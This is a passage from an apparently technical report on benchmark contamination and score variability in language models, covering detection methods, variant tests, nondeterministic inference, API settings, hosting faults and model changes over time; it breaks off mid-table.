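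*Uncovering the Tells* (Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that checks whether a model predicts the next word of a text better when the prompt also contains extracts from the same dataset. The extracts usually help with text the model hasn't seen but can disrupt its recall of memorised text. On open-weight models with known training data, the method ranked a seen dataset above an unseen one about 95% of the time.

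The method did not work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Without the extracts, the models replied conversationally 93% of the time instead of continuing the text. The method also requires the tester to write the beginning of the model's reply, which some providers no longer allow for newer models. Lau and colleagues conclude that text-only evidence cannot prove that a developer used particular data in training.

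### The tax-law study

In *Reasoners or Translators?* (May 2026), Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues tested whether models had already seen SARA, a benchmark of short tax cases. In most of the cases, the model decides whether a statement follows from the facts and the tax rules. In the rest, it calculates the tax.

They turned the cases into a quiz. Each question shows an original case, three reworded copies and "none of the above", and the model must pick the version that appears in SARA. Models tend to favour certain answer positions, so the team first ran the quiz with four reworded copies and no original. They then put the originals in positions that the model seldom chose, and calculated

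contamination score = (p − c) / (1 − c)

where p is how often the model picks the original and c is how often it chose the same position when no original was there. If p is 80% and c is 10%, the score is 78%. The table gives the lowest and highest score for each model and its accuracy on the two kinds of case, in percent.

| Model | Contamination score | Statements | Calculations |
|---|---|---|---|
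| Gemini 3 Pro | 90.5–92.0 | 94.9 | 81.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 67.1–73.0 | 89.7 | 72.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 55.7–61.0 | 93.0 | 69.8 |
| GPT-5.1 | 46.9–57.0 | 93.8 | 82.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 30.8–37.0 | 85.7 | 41.7 |
| GPT-4o | 24.5–29.0 | 83.5 | 10.4 |

Kordjamshidi and colleagues suggest that newer models score higher because recent web collections contain more text like SARA. Newer models may also be better at spotting an original they have never seen. The original is likely to be the version most similar to the others, because all three copies come from it, and a language model's rewordings may have a recognisable style. The first quiz can't correct for this, because it contains no originals. A quiz made in the same way from newly written cases would show how often each model picks out an original it hasn't seen.

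The contamination score also rises with accuracy, but a more capable model could score higher on both without one causing the other. Across the nine models with both figures, the correlation between contamination score and accuracy on statements is about 0.7, but it falls to about 0.3 without the two weakest models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. GPT-5.1 was more accurate than GPT-5.2 on both kinds of case, despite its lower contamination score. Kordjamshidi and colleagues accept that the correlation does not establish a cause, yet they conclude that reported performance is "substantially inflated by data contamination".

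Their best evidence for this comes from variants. On statements that require a calculation, Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell from 99% to 86% when the numbers in the case changed, and to 75% when the numbers in the tax rules changed too. GPT-4.1, which had a much lower contamination score, rose from 80% to 82% and then 84%. Memorisation would produce this pattern, but GPT-4.1 also started with lower accuracy, so it had less to lose. The false statements in the changed cases give a tax figure only 1% to 5% away from the correct one, so they may be harder to reject than those in the original cases.

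Gemini's accuracy stayed between 96% and 98% when it only translated each case into a logical program, which a computer then ran to get the answer. This fits both explanations, because the computer calculates exactly and doesn't use memorized cases.

### When the training data contain variants

Suppose a model trains on the variant about Tomas's lemons but never sees the original problem about Maya's pencils. It has learned the solution to both, so it may solve the original and every other variant and show no variant drop. A completion probe would find nothing either, because the model never saw the original wording.

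Spiesberger and colleagues found that this kind of contamination is common. Olmo 3's training data contained equivalents of every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, and of 76% of the problems they checked from CodeForces, a programming contest site. No single standard filter removed more than 6.5% of these equivalents.

They also trained Olmo 3 on rewritten versions of half the problems in MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning about short stories. Accuracy rose by about 20 points on both that half and the half left out of training. When rewrites made up only 4 in 10,000 training items, the rate they estimated for real data, accuracy on the unseen problems still rose by 10 to 11 points. Scores on related benchmarks mostly did not improve. A private benchmark built to match a public one, like GSM1k, may therefore miss some of the score inflation.

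Liang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DVD*, tried to detect variant contamination directly. Their method, published in January, has three steps:

1. The model answers a question 50 times, with some randomness in its choice of words.
2. For each answer, the tester adds up the log probabilities of the 20 least likely tokens and divides by the answer's length.
3. The tester calculates the variance of the 50 results.

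Liang and colleagues argue that a model trained on a variant sometimes follows a remembered solution and sometimes works the problem out from scratch. If it follows memory in a fraction w of its answers, and the average results of the two kinds of answer differ by d, the switching adds w(1 − w)d² to the variance of the results. High variance therefore suggests contamination.

DVD was tested on open-weight Qwen models that had been deliberately trained on variants. Given one contaminated question and one clean one, it scored the contaminated question higher 67% to 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Older methods were mostly less accurate, and some were worse than guessing. But DVD was still wrong on about a quarter to a third of these pairs, which is too often to settle whether a model had seen a particular question.

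Liang and colleagues excluded closed models because they could not practically train them on variants to create known cases of contamination. DVD also needs the log probabilities of the model's answers, so outsiders can't run it on most current closed models.

### OpenAI's evidence on SWE-bench Verified

Developers can examine their own models more closely. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* explained why the company had stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark it had helped create. The benchmark consists of 500 programming tasks from open-source projects. In each task, the model reads a description of a fault and changes the code, and hidden tests check the result.

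OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. The tests for one task require a parameter called edit_only, which the description does not clearly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning, which an outsider would not normally see, mentioned the parameter and roughly which version of the software had introduced it.

OpenAI then had GPT-5 question Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and a chat version of GPT-5.2 about every task. GPT-5 had the official solution and 15 turns to draw out details of the task. One model rated how much each reply revealed, and another checked that GPT-5 had not given the answer away. For some tasks, all three questioned models reproduced the official fix or specific wording from the task description.

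The published examples vary in how strongly they suggest that a model has seen the benchmark. GPT-5.2 produced the fix after a hint that the program "shouldn't make a database query when username is None". A good programmer could guess much of the change from that hint. Claude reproduced a code comment word for word, which is much harder to guess. But that comment was in the project's public code before the fix, so Claude may have memorised the project rather than the benchmark. Gemini was given only the task's identifier and recalled both the fault and the corrected line.

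OpenAI's account establishes that models had seen some of the tasks, and OpenAI says that exposed models are more likely to succeed. It doesn't report how many tasks each model could reproduce or how much this raised its score.

Contamination was only one of OpenAI's reasons. It also audited 138 tasks that its o3 model often failed, and found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them, or about 82 tasks (16% of the benchmark). A model that scores above 84% must have passed some of these flawed tasks, which could be a sign of exposure. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, where the same probe found fewer and milder cases of contamination. It withdrew that recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after estimating that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were broken.

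### Combining a probe with a variant drop

A probe can help explain a drop in accuracy on variants if the tester uses the same questions for the probe and the variant test. Suppose a model loses 12 points on variants of the questions it can complete from memory, but only 1 point on variants of the others. Larger numbers or unclear wording in the variants should affect both groups about equally, so memorisation is the likely explanation, provided that the groups are similar in difficulty. If the model loses 6 points on both groups, memorisation is probably not the cause. If it can complete many questions but shows no drop, it may be able to solve them without relying on memory, or its training data may have included variants too.

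A failed probe can't rule out memorisation, because a model may benefit from having seen a question even if it can't reproduce it. Developers may train models not to repeat copyrighted text, or add filters that block it, but neither measure necessarily removes what the model learned from the text.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) showed in *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* that further training can hide a model's exposure to a benchmark. They trained an open-weight model on benchmark questions with worked solutions, then briefly trained it on other questions with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. Detection methods became less accurate, but the model still averaged 45.6% on six benchmarks, compared with 40.5% for a model given the same training without the benchmark questions. Many of those methods used log probabilities, so someone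 with only a closed model's answers would have even less chance of detecting the exposure.

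## Why the same test gives different scores on the same model

A tester who sends the same questions to the same closed model twice will usually get two different scores. Part of the difference is chance in the model's answers. The rest can come from the request settings, the software around the model and the computers that run the test. Many closed models' measured score drops on variant questions are between 1 and 5 points, and a difference in setup can easily change a score by as much.

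### Sampling and temperature

At each step of an answer, the serving software samples the next token according to the probabilities that the model has calculated. Suppose that at some point in a solution the model gives "leaves" a probability of 60%, "is" 30% and "makes" 10%. The temperature, T, changes these probabilities before the pick:

new probability ∝ (old probability)^(1/T)

At a temperature of 1, the probabilities stay the same. At 0.5, the software squares them and rescales the results to add up to 100%, which gives 78%, 20% and 2%. The lower the temperature, the more often the software picks the most likely token, and at zero it always does. Two related settings remove unlikely tokens. Top-k keeps only the k most likely tokens, and top-p keeps the most likely ones until their probabilities add up to p. With a top-p of 0.9, "makes" could never appear.

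At temperature zero, sampling involves no randomness, so identical requests should get identical answers. In practice they often don't.

### Why answers vary at temperature zero

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, traces the variation to rounding. Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. For example, a computer that keeps three significant digits can get two different answers for 1,230 + 4 + 4. If it adds from left to right, it rounds 1,234 to 1,230, adds the second 4 and rounds to 1,230 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,238, which it rounds to 1,240.

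Thinking Machines argues that the calculations models use to produce text rarely depend on which of a graphics chip's many processors finishes first. A common explanation for the differing scores is that these processors finish in an unpredictable order, which changes the order of the additions. Thinking Machines tested this by repeating one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on such a chip, and every result was identical to the last digit.

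A model's outputs depend on how many requests the server processes together, in batches that combine requests from different customers. In a large batch, each processor can compute a whole sum by itself. In a small batch, some processors would be idle, so the software splits each sum among several of them and combines the partial results, which changes the order of the additions and therefore the rounding. The batch size depends on how many other people are using the service at that moment. The server would repeat its output exactly if it received the same set of requests again, but each customer controls only their own requests.

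The resulting differences are tiny, and the most likely token usually stays the same. But when two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny change can reverse their order, and the model then generates the rest of its answer from a different preceding text.

Thinking Machines measured the effect on an open-weight Qwen model with 235 billion parameters. It sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different responses, the most common appearing 78 times. The responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". The team then replaced the software for three types of calculation with versions that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. When it repeated the test, all 1,000 responses were identical.

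The fix makes the model slower. Generating 1,000 short texts with a smaller Qwen model took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first version of the fix, and 42 seconds with an improved version, which is about 60% longer than the standard software took. Thinking Machines had made little effort to speed up the fix and considers the slowdown acceptable.

Customers of a closed API cannot apply this fix because it replaces software on the provider's servers. They also can't see the batch size or hold it constant. Thinking Machines believes varying load is the main reason nearly all such services give varying answers, but it tested only an open-weight model, and outsiders cannot confirm the cause for a closed one.

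In *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, Nicholson (2026) sent each prompt 20 or 30 times at temperature zero. OpenAI's closed GPT-4o-mini gave roughly five to seven different texts per prompt, and a small Llama model on Nicholson's own hardware gave two or three. Other customers' requests can't explain the variation in the Llama model, which handled one request at a time. One possible cause is that some serving software stores its work on a prompt and reuses it when the prompt is repeated, which can also change the order of the additions. Nicholson compared only the wording, and two differently worded solutions can reach the same answer.

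Scores vary between runs, especially on long tasks, where an early difference can send the model down another path. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 attempts at the programming tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked. Even at temperature zero, the standard deviation between runs was more than 1.5 points. If single runs have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the difference between two of them has a standard deviation of about 2.1, so a gap of 4 points could be chance. Bjarnason and colleagues warn that reported improvements of 2 to 3 points may be noise.

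All of this is prediction noise, which averages out over repeated tries. There is no reason to think rounding favours wrong answers or harms variants more than originals. A difference in settings is a bigger problem because it can shift all the scores in one direction, and repeating the questions doesn't correct this.

### Which settings testers can control

| Setting | What it affects | What customers of current closed APIs can do |
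|---|---|---|
| Temperature, top-p, top-k | Randomness in the choice of tokens | Usually nothing when the model reasons before answering |
| Seed | The random numbers used in sampling | Request repeatable sampling from some providers, without a guarantee |
| Reasoning effort | How much the model reasons before it answers | Choose a level, but on some models not "off" |
| Token limit | The maximum length of a response | Choose any limit up to the model's maximum |
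| System prompt | Standing instructions for the model | Write their own, but not see or remove the provider's |
| Tools | Access to code, web search and other programs | Choose which tools to offer, but not always force the model to use one |

The three largest providers have restricted temperature in different ways. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove temperature, top-p and log probabilities from any request that uses reasoning. GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6 Luna can run without reasoning, but testers can't set the temperature of GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol at all because those models always use reasoning. Amazon's cloud service, AWS, sells access to Claude, and its *Claude Fable 5.1* says the model accepts only a temperature of 1.0.

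Google deprecated temperature, top-p and top-k in July 2026. According to Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.6 Flash*, the model ignores custom values for these settings. Schmalbach points out in a blog post about the change that an old request can remain valid but no longer give its writer the expected control. A researcher who reuses an old test program could therefore report results "at temperature zero" for a model that never ran at that temperature.

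Being unable to set the temperature does little statistical harm, since Miller and Wang showed that lowering it mostly turns noise that testers can average away into noise that they can't. It does make comparisons with older studies harder, because nobody can repeat a temperature-zero study on a model that runs only at 1.0.

A seed is a starting number for the random choices, and the same seed should produce the same choices. OpenAI has deprecated this setting and warns in *Create chat completion* that "Determinism is not guaranteed". Google makes only a "best effort" to repeat a response, according to Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters*. A seed couldn't solve the rounding problem anyway, because it fixes only the random draw, and rounding can change the probabilities the software draws from.

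Reasoning effort is easy to overlook because every model has a default level. Claude Fable 5.1 defaults to high and GPT-6.1 Sol to medium, and Google's *What's new in Gemini 3.8 Flash* lists medium as that model's default too. A tester who leaves the setting alone is therefore comparing models at different levels. Choosing the same level for each model doesn't make the comparison equal either, because the companies share no definition of "high". Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* explains that the model decides how much to reason and that a request for a fixed amount returns an error. Testers can record how many tokens each model used, but they can't make the amounts equal.

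GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 can write up to about 128,000 tokens per response, but a tester may set a lower limit to save money. OpenAI's API reports why each response ended, so testers can identify the ones that reached the limit. Claude Fable 5.1 returns a label when its safety filters decline a request. Testers can also choose to have declined requests passed to another model, but the score then partly reflects that model's answers.

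Tool settings can affect scores on tests in which models solve problems by writing programs, as in Kutakh's study. Claude Fable 5.1 rejects requests that force it to use a tool, so the tester can only ask for tool use in the prompt, and the model may use the tool on some problems but not others.

### Prompts, agent software and providers

Epoch AI examined how much such choices matter, with GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice questions in graduate-level science, as its main example. Four widely used test programs word the instructions differently, and their default temperatures range from 0 to 1. One program also varies the system prompt by model. For example, it gives two older Claude models a long prompt and reasoning models none.

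Changing the prompt and temperature moved the average score of gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, between 74% and 80%. Scores varied about as much when nothing in the setup changed, so the wording of the instructions probably has little effect on a modern reasoning model in a simple test. However, the experiment included no closed models, and its 198 questions are too few to rule out an effect of a few points.

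The choice of agent software had a clearer effect. This software, often called a scaffold, gives the model its tools and instructions and carries out its commands. On SWE-bench Verified, switching scaffolds changed the results by up to 11% for GPT-5, a closed model, and by up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model. Epoch AI recommends using one standard scaffold to compare models, and leading products such as Anthropic's Claude Code to find out the most that a model can do. However, a standard scaffold may suit one model better than another, and if each model has its own scaffold, the scores reflect the quality of the software as well as that of the model.

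The way a program connects to a model can affect the model's score. Epoch AI cites OpenAI's report that using its newer API instead of the older one raised scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 3%. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, reported a 23-point difference on a test of customer-service tasks.

The largest source of error was the company that hosts the model. Epoch AI ran several open-weight models on GPQA Diamond through different hosts, four times each, and found these faults among others:

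- Some hosts rejected requests because too many had arrived, and the test counted each rejection as a wrong answer after up to three retries.
- Some returned empty or incomplete answers, or applied a lower token limit than they advertised.
- One never received the reasoning setting that the tester had chosen, so gpt-oss scored the same at all three levels.

Hosts also ran GLM-4.6, which was new at the time, noticeably worse than they ran the more established Qwen3. This is a particular problem for testers, who want to publish results as soon as a model comes out.

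These findings cover only open-weight models, which any company can host. A closed model has far fewer hosts, and its developer usually runs the main one, but its scores could still vary by host. Claude Fable 5.1, for example, is available through five services, including Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's. Epoch AI did not test whether a closed model scores the same on each service it is available through. The safest course is to use one service for the whole test and name it in the results.

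### Developers' scores and independent scores

With so many choices in how to run a test, a developer could pick the ones that raise its own model's score. Epoch AI looked for signs of this by comparing developers' published GPQA Diamond scores with its own. It used the best model it had tested from each of eight developers. Scores are in percent.

| Model | Access | Developer's score | Epoch AI's score | Difference in points |
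|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Closed | 85.7 | 84.5 | 1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Closed | 74.9 | 73.2 | 1.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Closed | 86.4 | 84.8 | 1.6 |
| Grok 4 | Closed | 87.5 | 87.0 | 0.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Open-weight | 69.8 | 67.0 | 2.8 |
| Qwen 3 | Open-weight | 71.1 | 70.7 | 0.4 |
| DeepSeek R1 | Open-weight | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 |
| Mistral Large | Open-weight | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 |

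None of the differences is significant, and Epoch AI concludes that systematic exaggeration is rare. The comparison rules out large exaggeration on this benchmark, but small exaggeration could easily go undetected. Epoch AI's scores have standard errors of 2.0 to 3.2 points, so a single difference would have to reach about 4 to 6 points to be significant.

Six of the seven models with a score published by their developer, including all four closed models, scored higher in the developer's test than in Epoch AI's. The average difference across the seven is 1.1 points. The eighth model is excluded because its developer, Mistral, had not published a score, so Epoch AI used another tester's result that Mistral had endorsed. If each difference were equally likely to go either way, a split at least as uneven as 6 to 1 would occur about 12% of the time, so this could easily be chance. Developers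 may also get higher scores because they know better how to run their own models. The comparison covers one benchmark and models released between 2023 and 2025.

### Computing resources in coding tests

In a coding test, the model installs packages and runs programs on a computer that the tester provides. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* described how much that computer can affect the score. Anthropic's engineers had noticed that their results on Terminal-Bench 2.0, the set of command-line tasks whose error bars Wang criticised, did not match the official leaderboard. Up to 6% of their tasks were failing because of faults in the test computers.

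Each Terminal-Bench task has a recommended amount of memory and processing power. Anthropic's system stopped a task as soon as it exceeded that amount, while the leaderboard's system allowed tasks to exceed it briefly. Anthropic's engineers ran one Claude model with the same agent software under six settings, from the strict limit to no limit. The table shows the results for three of them.

| Limit | Tasks lost to computer faults | Model's score |
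|---|---|---|
| Recommended amount, strictly enforced | 5.8% | Baseline |
| Three times that amount | 2.1% | No significant change (p = 0.40) |
| No limit | 0.5% | 6 points higher (p < 0.01) |

Raising the resource limit to three times the recommended amount prevented most of the faults but hardly changed the score, because the model would have failed most of the affected tasks anyway. Above that level, the extra resources helped it solve more tasks. The limit also affects which approach succeeds, and therefore which model scores higher. On one task that requires fitting a statistical model to data, some language models start by installing a large collection of data-science software, which exhausts the memory under a strict limit before they have written any code. Others write the mathematics from scratch and need much less memory.

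The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, whose tasks need fewer resources. With five times the usual memory, scores on 227 problems rose by 1.54 points. Anthropic found a similar pattern with several of its own models but did not test other companies' models rigorously.

The engineers also noticed that scores changed with the time of day, probably because the API responds more slowly when it is busy, but they did not measure this. A developer can reserve servers for its own tests, which outsiders generally can't do. Anthropic recommends running coding tests at several times of day and on several days, and doubting any difference below 3 points unless the setups are documented and match.

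Few of the variant tests on mathematics problems involve such a computer, so memory limits don't affect most of them. Slow responses and failed requests can affect any test that uses an API.

### How unequal conditions create a false drop

A variant test compares two sets of scores, so anything that affects only one set can look like a variant drop. The simplest way to make this mistake is to take the score on the originals from a developer's announcement and run only the variants. GPT-5's published score on GPQA Diamond was 1.2 points higher than Epoch AI's. That gap is larger than the 0.8-point drop that Kirtane and colleagues measured for GPT-5 on reworded problems. A difference in reasoning effort could have a much larger effect. If a model solves 90% of problems at its highest effort level and 84% at its default, running the originals at the highest level and the variants at the default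 would produce a 6-point drop even if the variants were no harder.

A model's scores can differ even under identical settings if conditions change during the test. Suppose a model can solve 95% of 1,000 original questions and 95% of their variants. Halfway through the test, the service becomes overloaded, and from then on 12% of requests fail. The tester's program marks the failed requests as wrong, so the expected scores on the originals and the variants depend on the order of the questions.

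| Order of questions | Originals | Variants | Apparent drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| All originals, then all variants | 95.0% | 83.6% | 11.4 points |
| Originals and variants interleaved | 89.3% | 89.3% | None |

The false drop of 11.4 points is more than eight standard errors, so it would pass any significance test. Those tests estimate how much the scores could vary by chance, and they can't detect that the two sets were run under different conditions.

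The tester interleaves the questions by sending each original and its variant back to back, in random order and with the same settings. They must be separate requests, or the prompt would contain both problems while the model solves one. If either request fails for technical reasons, the tester can repeat both. Spreading the pairs over several days, as Anthropic recommends, keeps the result from depending on the load at one particular time. Because the two requests in a pair run close together, changes in load and any changes the provider makes to the model during the test affect originals and variants about equally.

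Interleaving protects the drop but not the scores themselves. In the example, both scores are still almost 6 points too low. Failed requests also hide part of any real drop. If the model can solve a share p of the originals and q of the variants, and a share e of all requests fail, the measured drop is

p(1 − e) − q(1 − e) = (p − q)(1 − e)

With 6% of requests failing, a true drop of 5 points would appear as 4.7.

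Interleaving also can't correct for a setting that harms variants more than originals. If larger numbers make the model reason for longer, the same token limit might cut off 1% of answers to originals and 4% of answers to variants. The tester would then measure a drop of up to 3 points even if the model could have solved every problem with a higher limit.

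## Models that change or disappear between tests

Running originals and variants side by side protects a comparison made within a few days, but it doesn't help a tester who repeats the test six months later or compares a new model with scores another team published last year. By then the developer may have changed or withdrawn the old model. In September 2026, OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Sol with GPT-6.1 Sol after a week. The new version scored 4 points higher on a combined index of benchmarks, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026).

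### Five kinds of change

Developers typically offer a model under two kinds of name. The developer can switch a general name, such as gpt-4o, to a newer version at any time. A snapshot name, such as gpt-4o-2024-05-13, refers to a dated version that the developer promises not to change. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering* (Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues, 2025) quotes OpenAI's promise that for snapshots "we won't make changes that impact the outputs", but notes that nobody has yet shown how well this holds in practice.

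Even if the developer keeps its promise, a snapshot prevents only one of the five changes in the table.

| Change | Example | Does a snapshot prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| New version behind an old name | The developer points a general name at a newer model | Yes |
| Fault in serving | Requests go to wrongly configured servers | No |
| Change in the surrounding product | A coding app lowers its default reasoning effort | No, but calling the API directly avoids most such changes |
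| Covert substitution | A host runs a cheaper model under the advertised name | No, because the customer sees only the name |
| Retirement | The developer withdraws the model | No, because developers retire snapshots too |

Changes to a product can be deliberate, accidental or malicious. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) mention three incidents in 2025 in which users of the social network X got a version of xAI's Grok with altered standing instructions. Two were attributed at the time to rogue employees and the third to a bad update.

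A tester who sees only a lower score can't tell which of these changes has happened. The two best-documented cases involve Anthropic's Claude, and in each case Anthropic took weeks to find the cause.

### Serving faults in August 2025

In September 2025, Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* explained why some users had been getting worse answers for about a month. The company traced the problem to three bugs in the systems that run Claude and said it never lowers quality because of demand or server load.

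From 5 August, one bug sent 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers that Anthropic was preparing for much longer prompts. On 29 August, a routine change in how the company spread its traffic made this misrouting more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. Follow-up requests tended to go to the same wrong server, so some users had many bad answers while others noticed nothing. The share of misrouted requests peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's cloud and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's.

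Another bug occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, such as Thai characters in an English answer or obvious errors in code. The remaining bug sometimes excluded the most likely token, but only at certain batch sizes, so the same prompt could succeed on one request and fail on the next. Anthropic had unknowingly masked this bug since December 2024 with a fix for a related problem, and exposed it by removing that fix.

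Anthropic normally checks changes with benchmarks, safety tests and small trial releases, but these did not reveal the problem. It gives several reasons:

- Its tests were too noisy, and Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake.
- Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong.
- The three bugs overlapped and caused different symptoms on different services, so the complaints did not point to a single cause.

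Simple arithmetic shows how hard such a fault is to see in a benchmark score. If a share s of requests goes to the wrong server and accuracy on those requests is L points lower, the overall score falls by

s × L

Anthropic did not publish how far scores fell on the affected requests. If they fell by 20 points, the overall score fell by 0.16 points in early August and by 3.2 points in the worst hour. In Miller's example, detecting a 3-point gap takes 969 questions. On the same assumptions, detecting a 0.16-point gap would take about 340,000.

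A tester who had run the originals in July and the variants during the worst hour would still have measured a false drop of about 3 points, even though both runs used the same model name. Anthropic has since developed more sensitive tests and decided to run them continuously on the systems that serve customers.

### Product changes in spring 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic investigated another wave of complaints, this time about its coding tool, Claude Code. Fortune (2026) reported that some users had cancelled their subscriptions and that a senior AI executive at AMD had called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks". Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes the problems to three changes that affected Claude Code and two related products, but not the API.

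| Dates in 2026 | What Anthropic changed |
|---|---|
| 4 March to 7 April | It lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium, to shorten long waits |
| 26 March to 10 April | It began deleting old reasoning from sessions that had been idle for an hour, but a bug repeated the deletion on every later turn |
| 16 to 20 April | It told the model to keep most final responses under 100 words and the text between tool calls under 25 |

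Again, the company's tests did not reproduce the problem at first. Two unrelated experiments helped hide the deletion bug from its engineers. The length limits had passed several weeks of internal testing. After the complaints, the company ran a broader set of tests, and one of them showed a 3% drop for both Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

Someone who ran these models inside Claude Code could have measured a real decline even though the models themselves had not changed. A tester who called the API directly and set the reasoning effort explicitly would not have seen it. Results obtained through a product therefore depend on the version of its software as well as on the model.

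Other developers have had incidents since then. On 13 October 2026, OpenAI's status page showed degraded performance for GPT-6.1 Sol in its Codex and Work modes, according to 每经网's *OpenAI称GPT-6.1 Sol Codex及Work模式性能下降，正排查问题* (2026), a Chinese news report. Two weeks later, OpenAI's notice *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026) listed three parts of the API as affected. OpenAI was still investigating when it posted the notice and had not said whether the answers were worse or only slower. Testers can at least compare the dates of their own requests with such notices.

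### What studies over longer periods found

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), the best-known study of changes over time, compared versions of ChatGPT on several benchmarks and found that its behaviour had changed. The versions were openly different, so the study is evidence about updates, not about snapshots that change without notice.

Critics replied that a model's behaviour can change without any loss of ability. Suppose a test asks whether each of 500 numbers is prime, and all of them are. A version that always answers yes scores 100% and one that always answers no scores 0%, although neither can recognise a prime number. Adding numbers that are not prime would show that both are equally bad at the task. A new version may also present its answers in a format that the scoring program rejects. Testers need to read a model's answers before concluding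 that it has got worse.

In *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs*, Venugopal, Mahjoubi and Olivetti (2026) repeatedly gave four GPT models the same prompts over 18 months. The prompts asked for a material's band gap, which determines how well it conducts electricity. The table gives the average error, in electronvolts, and the largest deviation from that average on any test date.

| Model | Average error | Largest deviation |
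|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.3 | 9% |
| GPT model with extra training on the task | 0.84 | 13% |
| GPT-3.5 | 2.4 | 19% |
| GPT-4o | 1.9 | 43% |

Venugopal and colleagues attribute the 43% jump to a change in what OpenAI served as GPT-4o on 20 November 2024. If the general name began to point to a newer version that day, testing a fixed snapshot would have prevented the jump. The smaller deviations are harder to interpret because Venugopal and colleagues did not test whether they exceed chance, and the largest of several deviations will look sizeable even if the model has not changed.

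Angermeir and colleagues collected 85 articles from two 2024 software-engineering conferences and tried to repeat the published work that used OpenAI models. Of the 69 articles that did, only 18 seemed to come with complete code and data, and the team could get the code to work for only five of those. It ran each of the five experiments up to 30 times, or until it had spent about $500, and checked whether the published figures fell within the middle 95% of the new results.

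| What the original study tested | Published figures within the range of the reruns |
|---|---|
| Translating computer code | None of those repeated |
| Summarising code | None of those repeated |
| Writing search patterns for text | 5 of 26 |
| Finding security flaws in code | About two-thirds |
| Sorting computer logs | 25 of 32 |

None of the five studies was fully reproduced, though Angermeir and colleagues count the last two in the table as partly reproduced. The largest gap was in code translation. The original study reported that 79.9% of translations from Python succeeded, but the reruns averaged about 52% and never exceeded 56%.

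These failures do not show that OpenAI changed a snapshot. In three of the five studies, the original researchers had not recorded which version they used, so Angermeir and colleagues had to guess. In a fourth, Angermeir and colleagues used a newer version than the original study had. They also had to repair code and, in one case, rebuild the scoring program. The low success rate is better evidence of poor record-keeping than of unstable models. Of the 85 articles, 35 came without code or data, another 15 had files too incomplete to recover, and eight did not name the model. Model retirement was the only obstacle specific to commercial models, and it affected at least four of the 18 studies that had seemed complete.

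### Comparing old and new answers

Outsiders can check whether a model has changed by comparing its current answers with its earlier ones. The simplest way is to repeat a benchmark, but this is expensive. The DailyBench project tested five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

A more general method compares the wording of the answers. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, describe a version developed by Gao, Liang and Guestrin. The tester collects many answers to the same prompts in two periods and counts how many tokens match, position by position, in each pair of answers. The difference between the periods is

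average matches within period 1 + average matches within period 2 − 2 × average matches between periods

If two answers from the same period share 20 tokens on average, and two answers from different periods share 17, the difference is 20 + 20 − 2 × 17 = 6. To judge whether a difference of 6 could be due to chance, the tester shuffles all the answers into two random groups, recalculates the difference, and repeats this many times. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a difference of 6 or more.

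### Tracking log probabilities

Log probabilities carry more information than the words of an answer, so a much shorter answer is enough. In the method that Chauvin and colleagues published in 2025, the tester sends the single letter "x", asks for one token in reply, and records the log probabilities of the 5 to 20 most likely tokens. These values fluctuate between identical requests, so the tester averages each token's value over many requests and calculates

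S = average of |mean log probability before − mean log probability after|

If the log-probabilities of three tokens change from −0.5, −1.8 and −2.9 to −0.7, −1.5 and −2.9, S is (0.2 + 0.3 + 0)/3 ≈ 0.17. The same shuffling procedure tests whether this value is larger than expected by chance.

Chauvin's team measured how sensitive three methods are to model changes, using five small open-weight models and 290 slightly altered copies. The detection score in the table is the chance that a method gives a changed model a higher value than an unchanged one, so guessing would score 50%. The costs are for one round of requests every hour at GPT-4.1 prices.

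| What the tester compares | Cost per year | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
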